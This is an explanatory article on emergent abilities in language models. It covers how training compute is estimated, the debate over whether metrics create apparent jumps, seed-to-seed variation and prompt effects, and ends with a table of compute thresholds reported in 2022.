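# Emergent abilities in language models: the compute they need and the models in which they can be studied

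## What an emergent ability is and how training compute is measured

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. Developers usually build them in families of different sizes, and on most tasks the larger models do somewhat better than the smaller ones. An ability is called emergent when the smaller models instead score close to zero, or no better than guessing, and the larger ones succeed. In the standard example, three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers gets 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion gets 8%, and one with 175 billion gets 80%. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats these figures from an earlier survey.

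Large models are expensive to train, so few people can study an ability that only large models have. Anyone who wants to know how such an ability works must first establish whether smaller models really lack it and how much training it takes to acquire.

### The parts of a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A model computes a probability for each possible next token from a sequence of tokens, using its parameters (also called weights), which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. The intermediate numbers it computes, called activations, vary with the input. Nearly all large language models are transformers, in which activations pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which pick out earlier tokens and carry information from them to the current one. GPT-3, which OpenAI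 described in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

Pre-training starts from random parameters. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Nobody types in facts or grammar, as an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes. Developers find out what a model can do by testing it afterwards. The seed is the number that determines the random starting parameters, and two runs that differ only in seed can produce models with different abilities. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters from some point during the run. An open-weight model is one whose final parameters anyone may download, though its developer may still keep the training data and checkpoints private.

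Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven.

A pre-trained model only continues text, so a researcher has to write a task as text to continue. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, made few-shot prompting popular. A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples (typically 10 to 100 in their tests) followed by an unsolved case, and the model's continuation counts as its answer. The model's parameters do not change. Brown and colleagues found that scores rose faster with model size on few-shot prompts than on prompts without examples, so the prompt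 format can affect the model size at which an ability appears.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one floating-point addition or multiplication. The usual estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and uses only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D.

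To process one token, the model multiplies nearly every parameter by an activation and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, or 4N. The two passes together cost 6N per token, and over the whole run:

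C ≈ 6 × N × D

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues use the more exact figure of 174.6 billion parameters and get 3.14 × 10²³ operations. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about ten years to finish.

The rule leaves out the part of attention's compute that grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues' formula puts this part at about 1.4% of the forward pass for GPT-3. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counted each operation for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the totals ranged from 0.99 to 1.10 times the 6ND figure. Totals for a single model can differ by more than that. For Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, 6ND gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations,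 while DeepMind first reported 5.76 × 10²³ and Hoffmann and colleagues later revised this to 6.3 × 10²³. A gap of a quarter hardly matters when comparing models whose compute differs a hundredfold, but it does matter to a claim that one model is just above a threshold and another just below.

Papers also count parameters in two ways. Kaplan and colleagues exclude the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes this difference in detail. The choice changes N by less than 1% for the full GPT-3, but embeddings make up roughly a third of the parameters in the smallest model of the same family, which has 125 million. Anyone comparing small models should therefore check which count a paper uses.

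In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N counts only those active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the rule this way to recent open models. Trinity Large, for instance, has 400 billion parameters, but only 13 billion are active for any one token, and with 17 trillion training tokens its compute comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper also lists Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its compute is 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3's.

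### From compute to loss

Compute is a count of work done, and the same amount of work can produce a better or a worse model. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

The constant L₀ (E in their notation) is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A / N^α is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters, and B / D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text. Both shrink as the model and its training data grow, but ever more slowly. The fitted values are L₀ = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, though the replication attempt *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later revised them.

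With the original constants, the formula gives the following rounded values for four models. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla to test their conclusions.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | 6ND (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.06 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
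| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ | 0.30 | 0.07 | 2.05 |

Gopher and Chinchilla used similar compute, but Gopher was trained on too little data, and Chinchilla beat it on a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that a developer with a fixed compute budget gets the lowest loss by increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often go far beyond this on purpose, because a small model trained for a long time takes little compute to run. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, was trained on about 21,000 tokens per parameter.

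Its row in the table is only an illustration. The formula was fitted to runs of at most about 500 billion tokens, all from one developer's text collection, and 36 trillion is far above that range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes the original runs well but predicts the loss of bigger runs less accurately as their compute increases beyond that of the runs used for fitting.

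In many model families from before 2022, every model had the same number of training tokens, so parameters and compute rose together and older plots of emergence had much the same shape against either. Parameters and compute no longer rise together across current models, so "larger" could mean either more parameters or more compute.

### The definition by scale

In the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues found, loss falls smoothly with scale, and some trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which scores did not change smoothly. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and they add that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it.

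The idea comes from physics. In his essay *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson argued against the assumption that anyone who knows the laws of elementary particles can work out the behaviour of everything made of them. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. He ended the essay with the idea that quantity can turn into quality. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, applied Anderson's idea to machine learning, and Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition of emergence from his.

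Wei and colleagues use the term for abilities that appear sharply and unpredictably. CSET observes that the one-sentence definition includes neither property. Read literally, it would cover any ability that builds up gradually with size, like the skills professional basketball players have gained since they were five. Wei and colleagues clearly mean something narrower. In their plots, the score stays near random until the model reaches some threshold of scale, then rises well above random. They compare this change to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

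Sharpness and unpredictability are separate properties, since a score could jump at a point that somebody had forecast correctly, or rise gradually in a way that nobody foresaw. Unpredictability depends on the forecasting method. On this definition, an ability is unpredictable if it can't be extrapolated from the performance of smaller models, but a better method might predict it. Sharpness depends on how performance is measured, and some researchers hold that the scoring rule creates the jump. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data may allow a smaller model to acquire it. A claim of emergence is therefore incomplete without the model family, the test and the range of compute.

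### Other meanings of the word

Many papers call an ability emergent if developers did not train for it. Krakauer and colleagues list numerical understanding, legal reasoning and reasoning by analogy among the examples. Pre-training aims only at predicting the next token, so this usage covers almost everything a model can do, and CSET accepts that in this broad sense every ability of a neural network is emergent. This usage does not depend on model size. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, formed an internal representation of the board, and researchers called this emergent without comparing models of different sizes. "Emergent misalignment", which means broad misbehaviour that follows narrow additional training, likewise refers to a side effect of training and not to an ability that smaller models lack.

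Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell want the term "emergence" used much more strictly, as it is in the study of complex systems. Their main example is a fluid, whose behaviour can be predicted from a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. They would speak of emergence in a language model only if researchers can find a similarly small set of internal variables that explains the model's behaviour without reference to individual weights and activations.

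On this view, a jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A computer program that lacks its final control loop fails completely and then works once someone adds it, but nobody would call that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues also stress that language models absorb a vast amount of structure from human text, so impressive behaviour may only reflect that structure. They regard OthelloGPT as a possible case of emergence, with reservations, because another study described its board representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and they find only weak evidence that the representation causes the model's correct moves.

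The wider literature on emergence gives them some support. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review that runs from physics to sociology, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. It notes that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. But researchers can apply the strict usage only after the hard work is over. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) adopts it as the standard and finds that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested against it. The definition by scale needs only test scores, so it is better for picking out abilities worth studying, but it leaves open whether any simple mechanism lies behind them.

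### Looking for the mechanism

Interpretability researchers look for such mechanisms by studying a model's internal computations through its weights and activations. They usually look for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. They can test a proposed circuit with activation patching, which involves copying internal values from one run of the model into another and checking whether the behaviour changes with them. Single activations are often hard to interpret, so researchers also train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

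Berti and colleagues would ask whether a simple circuit tracks a supposedly emergent ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour well enough that the individual weights can be ignored. Answering these questions requires a model that can do the task. If a model adds three-digit numbers no better than chance, it contains no working method of addition to trace. The researcher also needs access to the model's parameters, which in practice means using an open-weight model or working at the company that trained it. The definition by scale requires a large amount of training compute, but a model trained with that much can still be small enough to examine with little compute, as Qwen3-1.7B illustrates. Such a model is suitable for this work if it turns out to have the ability.

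## Testing whether an ability is emergent

When small models score near zero on a task and large ones succeed, the large models may have an ability that the small ones lack. But the scoring rule may hide gradual progress, or the test may have too few questions to catch a small model's rare successes. Each point on the plot usually comes from a single training run, which may have gone unusually well or badly, and a small model may fail only because it can't follow the prompt. Researchers can check these possibilities one at a time, starting with the metric, because rescoring saved outputs takes almost no compute.

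### Changing the metric

The metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of metric can make steady improvement look like a jump. Their argument starts from the loss on a single token, which falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. For illustration they use a power law:

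loss per token = (N / c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match, which gives a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

accuracy ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss)

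Token edit distance is a gentler metric. It counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the output into the correct answer. Its expected value is about L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The formulas give these values:

| p | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Wrong tokens out of 5, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
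| 0.5 | 0.69 | 3% | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 17% | 3% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 59% | 35% | 0.5 |

Each step adds 0.2 to p, but the first step raises five-token accuracy by 14 percentage points and the second by 42. With ten tokens, the smallest model appears unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the independence assumption is false. The digits of a sum share carries, for instance, so one mistake makes another more likely. When mistakes cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely right than p^L implies, and the curve is less steep. If a model gets either every token in an answer right or every token wrong, exact-match accuracy equals the per-token accuracy p, so using exact match doesn't make the curve steeper. The formula shows how a metric could produce a jump, but data are needed to test whether it did.

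Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way, because the usual grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. With two options, a rise in the correct option's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 moves the grade from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy made the familiar jump as the models grew. The improvement looked smooth when the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance.

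They also created jumps on purpose. They trained small image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cut-off, the count rose abruptly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters appeared to gain the skill suddenly when the metric required three correct answers in a row. These experiments show that a metric can produce a jump in networks where nobody had reported one, but they don't show how many of the published jumps in language models arose this way.

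Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, estimate how far a strict metric can move the threshold. They consider an answer with k fields, all of which must be right. If the shortfall in a model's confidence on one field shrinks as scale to the power −α, with α > 0, then requiring all k fields to be right multiplies the scale needed to reach a given score by k^(1/α). With five fields and an α of 0.5, that is a factor of 25. They also gave such a task to a panel of contemporary language models. Exact match stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly across the panel.

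### Counting jumps in BIG-Bench

Arithmetic is only one task, so Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. To find jumps in its published results they used a formula from the benchmark's own authors:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared difference between neighbouring sizes)

The sign is positive if the best score belongs to a larger model than the worst one. The formula divides the total change by a typical step between consecutive model sizes, so a curve that is mostly flat and then jumps gets a high value. In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the median of their squares is 100. The square root of that median is 10, so the emergence score is (90 − 5) / 10 = 8.5.

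According to the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100. Berti and colleagues consider this too strict and suggest that values from 20 to 100 might also qualify, though their own example scores below 20. A more serious problem is that the result depends more on how flat the rest of the curve is than on the size of the jump. Task scores of 5%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 20% give 150, although the largest model still fails most of the time. The formula also needs results from many model sizes. The standard figures for three-digit addition, 1%, 8% and 80%, give only 1.5, because with two steps the jump itself raises the median. The score can help identify curves worth examining, but a fixed cut-off will misclassify many of them.

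Under this formula, at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues also examined a list of cases that Jason Wei, first author on the 2022 emergent abilities paper, had labelled by hand. More than 92% of these cases appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match. They argue that if emergence were a property of the tasks, it should appear under all reasonable metrics.

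Two very common metrics would account for many of the claimed cases whatever the cause, so the percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds. It is still evidence, because BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, and jumps could have appeared under the others. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some apparent jumps would occur by chance, because BIG-Bench offers at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or nearly 90,000 combinations.

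A more direct test used LaMDA, a family of Google models whose outputs are available through BIG-Bench. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues count only three tasks in this test. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some claimed emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

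### Replies to the metric argument

Some critics accept the calculations but not the conclusion. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Jason Wei's view that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. Berti and colleagues make a similar point about token edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but only one edit away. The metric gives credit to strings that look like the right answer. A model could also earn partial credit by learning only the easy parts of the task, such as the final digit of a sum, which requires no carrying. Smooth progress in edit distance therefore shows that something improved in the small models, but not necessarily their ability to add.

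The survey also disputes how smooth the rescored curves are. It finds irregularities at several answer lengths and notes that Schaeffer and colleagues matched their formula to the data by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test. The question is hard to settle with four models, the largest of which has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A break anywhere in that gap would look much like a steep but continuous rise.

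Wei and colleagues had themselves examined the metric in 2022, using six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA models with up to 27 billion parameters scored close to random. They plotted the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers and found that it improved even among these small models on all six tasks. On the three tasks where the model writes out an answer, the loss curve also had an "elbow", where improvement speeds up, at the same scale as the jump in the ordinary score. Both sides therefore agree that small models make progress that the ordinary score doesn't show. Wei and colleagues still call the tasks emergent, because they could not predict from the loss curve at what scale the ordinary score would rise.

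The other three tasks were multiple-choice, and on these the falling loss is a poor sign of progress. As LaMDA models grew, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as for the right one, which Wei and colleagues attribute to larger models giving less extreme probabilities. Less extreme probabilities can lower the loss without any gain in ability. On a two-option question, a model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 99% has an average loss of 2.3 on the correct option. A model that gives each option 50% has a loss of 0.69. The Brier score also improves, from 0.49 to 0.25, although neither model identifies the correct option better than chance.

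This weakens the LaMDA rescoring, which applied the Brier score to the same model family's results on multiple-choice tasks. Some of the smooth improvement may come from larger models being less overconfident. A better measure is how far the correct option's probability exceeds that of the others. In Wei and colleagues' plots, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options are close in the smaller models and separate at a certain scale, where accuracy also rises substantially.

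Another reply to the metric argument is that some tasks jump even when the metric gives partial credit. Such jumps are weak evidence when the metric is BLEU or ROUGE, which reward overlap with a reference text but can still change sharply. Wei and colleagues found jumps on three tasks under every metric that BIG-Bench provides for them, including these two. Berti and colleagues list transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and questions about the periodic table among such tasks, along with French-to-English translation, where Jacob Steinhardt had reported a jump in BLEU. BLEU multiplies the scores for matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so an answer with no matching run of four words gets zero however good it is otherwise. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simulations, BLEU and ROUGE both fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from about 5% to 10%.

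Stronger evidence comes from experiments with properly continuous measures. Berti and colleagues cite Du and colleagues, who still found jumps when they used the Brier score, and Gu and colleagues, who found abrupt transitions in validation loss. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the literature still shows discontinuities under continuous metrics and on answers that take a single step. In the same article, the computer scientist Tianshi Li said that nobody had explained how to tell in advance which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, so the abilities remain unpredictable in practice.

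The metric argument is stronger against claims based on long exact-match answers than against claims based on multiple-choice tests, where the supposedly better metric is also flawed. For each task, researchers should plot at least one continuous metric beside the usual score and find out what a small model has to improve to do better on that metric.

### Enlarging the test set

A model that scores zero on a short test may still succeed occasionally. If its true accuracy is 0.1%, the chance that it gets none of 200 questions right is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A researcher would need about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

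On a five-digit answer, an accuracy of 0.1% is about a hundred times better than random digits would do. By the p^L formula, a model reaches that accuracy if it gets each digit right a quarter of the time. Exact match makes small models' scores too low for an ordinary test to measure, so the two problems make each other worse. Schaeffer and colleagues generated many more arithmetic questions for their GPT-3 models and found that all four scored above chance, even on exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as their formula predicts.

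They plotted these results on a logarithmic axis, which makes small values visible. Berti and colleagues object that such an axis also flattens a jump. On longer answers, accuracy rose from under 10% in models of about 10 billion parameters to nearly 100% in those of about 100 billion, which they suggest is a significant jump. It is significant for anyone who wants to use the model. But the larger test shows that the small models did not lack the ability completely, and it provides non-zero scores from which a forecaster could have extrapolated. It therefore weakens the claim that the ability was absent more than the claim that it rose steeply.

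Small tests can also produce false jumps. Logical arguments, one of the six tasks in Wei and colleagues' loss analysis, has only 32 questions, so each question moves the score by about 3 points. A model guessing among four options on a test of that length will typically score nearly 8 points above or below 25%. Wei and colleagues warn about noise in this task, and they left some other BIG-Bench tasks unclassified because those tasks had so few examples.

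Arithmetic is convenient because a program can generate unlimited questions. Human-written exams have a limited number of questions, so a researcher using them should at least report a confidence interval. For example, a model that gets all 200 questions wrong could still have a true accuracy of up to about 1.5%.

### Repeating the training run

Scaling plots usually show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated the runs with different random seeds. At each of several model sizes, they trained 250 small transformers on a counting task and 200 on an addition task. For each task, all runs of a given size used the same data and settings. The addition models trained on problems with up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit ones.

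At many sizes, some runs handled the longer problems well and others mostly failed, with few in between. The shape of a scaling curve therefore depended on which group each run happened to fall into. Among the counting models, one seed gave a curve with a sudden jump and another a nearly straight line.

Suppose, for example, that 10% of runs succeed at one model size and 60% at the next. With one run at each size, there is a 54% chance that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which looks like an emergent ability. Both models fail 36% of the time, both succeed 6% of the time, and only the smaller one succeeds 4% of the time.

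In the addition experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score jumped at a certain model size. The share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs both changed gradually over the same range. On this account, the jump in any single run is real because the model either learned a general method or didn't, but the probability of learning that method changes smoothly with model size.

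Zhao and colleagues did find one abrupt change in the distribution itself. A cluster of successful runs appeared once the addition models had 3 layers, or 2 attention heads per layer. On the counting task, one-layer models of every width failed on sequences longer than those in training, although they were almost perfect at the trained lengths. Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which successful runs first appear as the minimum capacity for the task. This size can be well below the one at which a typical run succeeds, so a single-run plot may put the threshold too high.

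The clusters can also explain why average accuracy on the counting task first fell and then rose as the models became wider. The successful runs kept getting better, and the dip came entirely from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded.

Repeating the full training of a large model so many times would take far too much compute, so for language models Zhao and colleagues started from two open-weight models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects. They did this with 80 different seeds for each mixture in the main experiments.

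When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, the runs split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher. The larger model reached that level in every run at 10%.

A model that scores 0% on MMLU is failing to produce an answer in the required form, since random guessing would score 25%. Much of the split is therefore in whether models produce that form, and only models above 25% had also recovered some knowledge. The runs also all began from the same pre-trained parameters, so the experiment measured how models relearn a skill after partial damage. It is reasonable evidence that chance matters in real language models, but it doesn't show how much two complete pre-training runs would differ.

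The clusters also appeared under continuous measures, so exact match and multiple-choice grading did not create them. For the arithmetic models, Zhao and colleagues took the highest token loss in each answer and averaged it over the test. This measure is continuous but sensitive to a single bad mistake, and the results still formed two groups. For the Qwen models, they applied Hartigan's dip test to the loss on MMLU answers. The test measures the gap between the observed distribution and the closest distribution with a single peak. With the 10% mixture they got p < 0.001, meaning that a single-peaked distribution would produce so large a gap less than once in a thousand samples. Clusters among the weakest models sometimes appeared in the loss but not in accuracy. General training loss, however, had a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds.

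In these experiments, a continuous measure closely related to p jumps between individual runs. This goes against the basis of the metric argument, since Schaeffer and colleagues assume that p rises smoothly with model size and that metrics then distort it.

A grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests what the clusters consist of. The researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both of two rules. One rule is to move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct English, and the other is to move the first auxiliary verb, which is a shortcut. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Most 3-layer runs scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently. Most 6-layer runs scored 100% because they had learned the correct rule, and some scored 0% because they had learned the shortcut.

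A few seeds may not reveal this. If 10% of runs at some size succeed, there is a 59% chance that five runs all fail, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Few groups can afford that many runs except with very small models.

### Comparing large populations of models

Researchers can also avoid relying on a few runs by using the thousands of models that other people have already trained. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) of two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. One snapshot covered 1,186 models scored on six benchmarks, and the other covered 4,569 scored on six harder ones.

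Scores on all twelve benchmarks changed continuously with model size, without a sharp transition. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones, and scores declined on three of the harder ones. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

The result is evidence against any claim that a given parameter count unlocks an ability in all models. It is much weaker evidence about jumps within a family. If each family acquires a skill suddenly but at a different size, the average over all families will still rise gradually. Leaderboard models differ in training data, training time and post-training, all of which would spread out the sizes at which jumps occur. The method also favours a smooth result, because Sun and Wang used generalised additive mixed models, a form of regression that fits smooth curves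 to data and so tends to round off a step.

### Controlling for the prompt

A model can have a skill and still fail the test because the prompt doesn't bring it out. The Qwen runs that scored 0% on MMLU clearly had a format problem, since even a model with no knowledge would get about a quarter of the questions right by guessing in the required form. Before concluding that small models lack knowledge or reasoning, a researcher should count how many of their answers are in that form. On multiple-choice questions, the researcher can also compare the probabilities the model gives to the options, which works even when the model wouldn't have written any of them.

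Prompts with solved examples raise the opposite problem, because they may supply part of the ability. Lu and colleagues investigated this in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?* (2023). In-context learning means picking up a task from the examples in a prompt. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested four model families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) on 22 tasks and separated the effect of solved examples from that of instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is additional training on tasks phrased as instructions.

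Without solved examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on 20 of the 22 tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which relies on memory, and a grammar test with nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent emergent abilities depend on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improves performance without producing genuine reasoning.

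If this is right, many separate jumps in task scores may have a single cause, which is that larger models are better at using examples. This would still be emergence under the definition by scale, but an interpretability researcher would look first for the mechanism that uses the examples, and then for mechanisms specific to each task.

Berti and colleagues doubt that the conclusion holds for later models. They point out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 96.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. These scores don't undermine the finding about older models, but they make it hard to maintain that language models can do little beyond recalling facts and copying the pattern of examples. Berti and colleagues don't repeat the experiment, though, and the high scores don't show what pre-training alone would have produced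 without examples, because developers trained these models much more extensively after pre-training and o3 also reasons at length before it answers.

Prompting and fine-tuning can also change a threshold greatly. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3, given a few solved examples in the prompt, began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. They also cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out intermediate steps. This began to help with eight-digit addition at 8.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, in a model with only 40 million parameters. The comparison isn't clean, because the model families differ and only the LaMDA models were fine-tuned. But the second threshold is more than two hundred times lower, on a longer sum, which suggests that small models' failure under ordinary prompting is weak evidence about whether networks of that size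 can add.

A fair comparison uses the same set of prompts for every model size, including versions with and without solved examples. If the jump in performance moves to a different model size when the wording changes, the threshold depends on the prompt as well as the task.

### How far each check goes

The checks have different blind spots, and a jump can pass one and fail another:

| Check | If the jump remains, this is not the cause | What the check cannot rule out |
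|---|---|---|
| Use a continuous metric | A cut-off in the scoring rule | A smooth gain from better-calibrated probabilities or easy parts of the answer |
| Enlarge the test set | Rare successes that the smaller test missed | Correct answers that the model memorised or guessed |
| Repeat with other seeds | One lucky or unlucky run | A lower threshold with different training data or a different architecture |
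| Vary the prompt | A format that only larger models can follow | An untried prompt or some fine-tuning that would bring out the ability in smaller models |

The third check is rarely affordable for large models. One run per size can show that a particular large model has the ability and that particular smaller ones failed under the prompts used, but not that every model of the smaller size would fail.

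## Finding the compute at which an ability appears

The compute threshold of an ability is the training compute at which the score first rises clearly above chance. To find it, a researcher takes a family of models with the same training recipe, estimates each model's training compute as 6ND, and plots the scores against compute on a logarithmic axis. The threshold lies between the training compute of the largest model that fails and that of the smallest model that succeeds.

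OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens, so a model's training compute is proportional to its size. On MMLU, the model with 13 billion parameters (2.3 × 10²² FLOP) does no better than guessing, and the one with 175 billion (3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) does much better. The family has no model in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that thirteenfold range.

The result also depends on what counts as success. The usual threshold for three-digit addition is the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, which gets 8% of the sums right. If success meant getting half the sums right, the threshold would be higher, again somewhere in that thirteenfold gap.

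### The thresholds of 2022

Wei and colleagues list more than twenty abilities with the compute of the smallest model that showed each one. These entries cover the range:

| Ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition with written steps, after fine-tuning | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million | LaMDA |
| Recognising toxic comments | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion | Gopher |
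| 3-digit addition and subtraction | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion | GPT-3 |
| Chain of thought on mathematical word problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion | LaMDA |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | 5.0 × 10²³ | 70 billion | Chinchilla |
| MMLU, 26 subjects | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion | Gopher |
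| Word in Context | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion | PaLM |

Unlike the other rows, two of them give the compute at which a model begins to do better by writing out intermediate steps before its answer. One is for chain-of-thought prompting, which shows the model worked examples so that it writes out these steps, and which begins to beat ordinary prompting at 1.3 × 10²³. The other is for 8-digit addition. A smaller model may solve some of the same problems without writing out the steps.

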